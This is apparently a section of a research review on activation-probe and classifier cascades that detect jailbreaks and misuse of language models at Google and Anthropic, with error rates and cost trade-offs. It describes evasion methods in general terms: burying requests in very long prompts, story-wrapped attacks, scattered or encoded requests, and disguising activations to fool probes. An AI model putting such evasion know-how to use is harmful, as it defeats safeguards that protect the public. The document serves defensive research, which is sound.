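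This partly answers the objection. Experts had selected lookalike questions for both training and testing, so the result shows that a probe can learn distinctions its developers anticipate, but it doesn't guarantee good results on lookalikes they haven't thought of. Comparing each probe with a classifier that uses only the text would show how much the activations add. Nikolenko and colleagues list such comparisons, including ones based on vocabulary, length and topic, as future work.

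### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones. The long test prompts were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each harmful one contained a single short request for help with an attack. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only the user's input.

A simple linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful passage in a very long prompt has almost no effect on the result. SALO avoids this by taking the highest score instead.

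However, more tokens also create more chances of an accidental high score. Suppose each token in a harmless prompt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. One of the team's probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

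The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two approaches. It calculates a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens, then keeps the highest average:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar{v}_t$$

Here $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight that depends on the token's activation. The probe uses ten sets of scores and weights. A single odd token has less influence, but the probe can still detect a run of harmful tokens.

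The table compares this windowed probe with two simpler probes and a prompted language model. The attention probe also uses learned weights but averages over the whole prompt.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Generated story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
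| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Windowed probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The windowed probe solved most of the long-prompt problem without any long training examples. An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better, missing 1.34% of long attacks, but cost 22 times as much to train.

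The last two columns show a different weakness. The known jailbreaks are existing attack templates applied to harmful requests. For the story attacks, another model hid each request in a narrative, and the team used an automatic grader to check that the answers were harmful. The story attacks are therefore closer to a test on successful attacks, and the windowed probe missed 42.46% of them. The two sets also differ in style, so success may not be the only reason the story attacks were harder to detect.

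Running a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running a language model classifier. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 8% of cases, the combined system had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report beating Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

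### Monitoring the answer as the model writes it

A probe that checks only the input can't catch an attack like the Claude 3.5 Haiku jailbreak, because the model represented the harm only while it was answering. Anthropic's newer system also monitors the reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier defence that used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past that defence by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in language whose meaning was clear only from the prompt. Such attacks can also make the model less capable, and two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, then looked for ways to reduce the computation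 required.

Their solution was a linear probe that uses activations from every layer while the model writes. Training it is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly. The team first averages the probe's output over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger it. With $\bar{z}_t$ for this average at token $t$, they weight the training loss by:

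$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the tokens with the highest scores. If a harmful exchange has average scores of −4, −3 and 3 at three points, and $\tau$ is 1, the last point receives 99.7% of the weight. The loss is then about 0.06, compared with 2.4 if all three points counted equally, so the probe can give the harmless beginning low scores without much penalty. If the whole exchange were harmless but had the same scores, the loss would be about 3, because the probe gave a high score to harmless text at the last point.

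The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than a small separate classifier and slightly more than a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse when it used fewer layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, the kind of error *False Sense of Security* would predict.

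In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. A month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic recorded what the system would do without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

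The table compares the final system with earlier versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
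| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is about 0.005 per thousand, but a count of one is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the rate for every other system in the table. The systems also protected different models during testing, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Still, 1,736 hours of attempts produced no attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions.

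These tests come closer than most to measuring successful attacks, because they count harmful answers that get past the system. But the system can stop an attack without identifying how it defeated refusal, because a harmful answer can trigger the probe in the same way whether the attack suppressed refusal or outweighed it.

The Anthropic and Google results are not directly comparable. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that Google's probes read one layer and only the input, and that they also cover a harder subject. Requests for help with a cyberattack can look very much like requests for help preventing one.

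Both systems look for misuse by users, but Anthropic also wants to monitor models for their own misbehaviour. In its December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that inspecting activations has become more urgent because more of a model's thinking may be missing from its written reasoning. Lindsey says the field still needs to improve, evaluate and deploy this approach, known as white-box monitoring.

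### False alarms when attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, a single detector raises many false alarms. A second stage can remove many of them, but only if it doesn't repeat the first stage's mistakes. Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks, or one in 10,000. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) is about 0.9%.

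The table shows what happens if a second detector checks everything the first one flags.

| Design | Requests sent to second stage | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | – | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second stage with the same rates and independent errors | 10,094 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Second stage that repeats 20% of the first stage's false alarms | 10,094 | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |
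| More sensitive first stage, then independent second stage | 50,094 | 94 | 500 | 16% |

If the two stages make independent errors, the second removes 99% of the false alarms and loses only five attacks. The improvement is much smaller if both stages react to the same alarming words. The last row uses a first stage that catches 99% of attacks but flags 5% of harmless requests. This recovers most of the lost attacks but sends five times as many requests to the second stage. Anthropic's design is similar, since its first stage also passes on about 5% of traffic.

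Cunningham and colleagues found that the rankings of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that a probe and a classifier make a good pair. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, and the combined system's precision depends mainly on whether the two agree on harmless requests.

The Google probe's 0.7% false positive rate on ordinary short prompts would mean about 7,000 false alarms per million prompts, which is too many to refuse outright but manageable if a language model checks them. Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate means about 500 refusals per million requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes, even if the system caught every attack. This is still a low rate for users, since only about one harmless request in 2,000 would be refused.

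How much a false alarm matters depends on what the operator does next. Refusing a request affects the user immediately, while a second automatic check uses only a little computing time. Low precision limits human review the most, because a reviewer using the single detector in the example would read about 106 flagged requests for each real attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Most published tests use attacks written without knowledge of the detector. Attackers can disguise a prompt's activations so that detectors that read activations classify it as harmless. Detection rates on a fixed collection of jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will perform against attackers who try to evade it.

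Neither Nikolenko and colleagues nor Kadali and Papalexakis tested attacks designed to evade their methods. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks, and that preventing them may be impossible. They suggest adding measures that apply to a user's account rather than a single prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues provide the best evidence of how a detector performs under sustained attack, because their testers could keep trying against the working system. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Testers in the bounty programme found no attack that worked on every question against the earlier two-stage system, which had no probe, but experts outside the programme found such attacks using automated tools and substantial effort.
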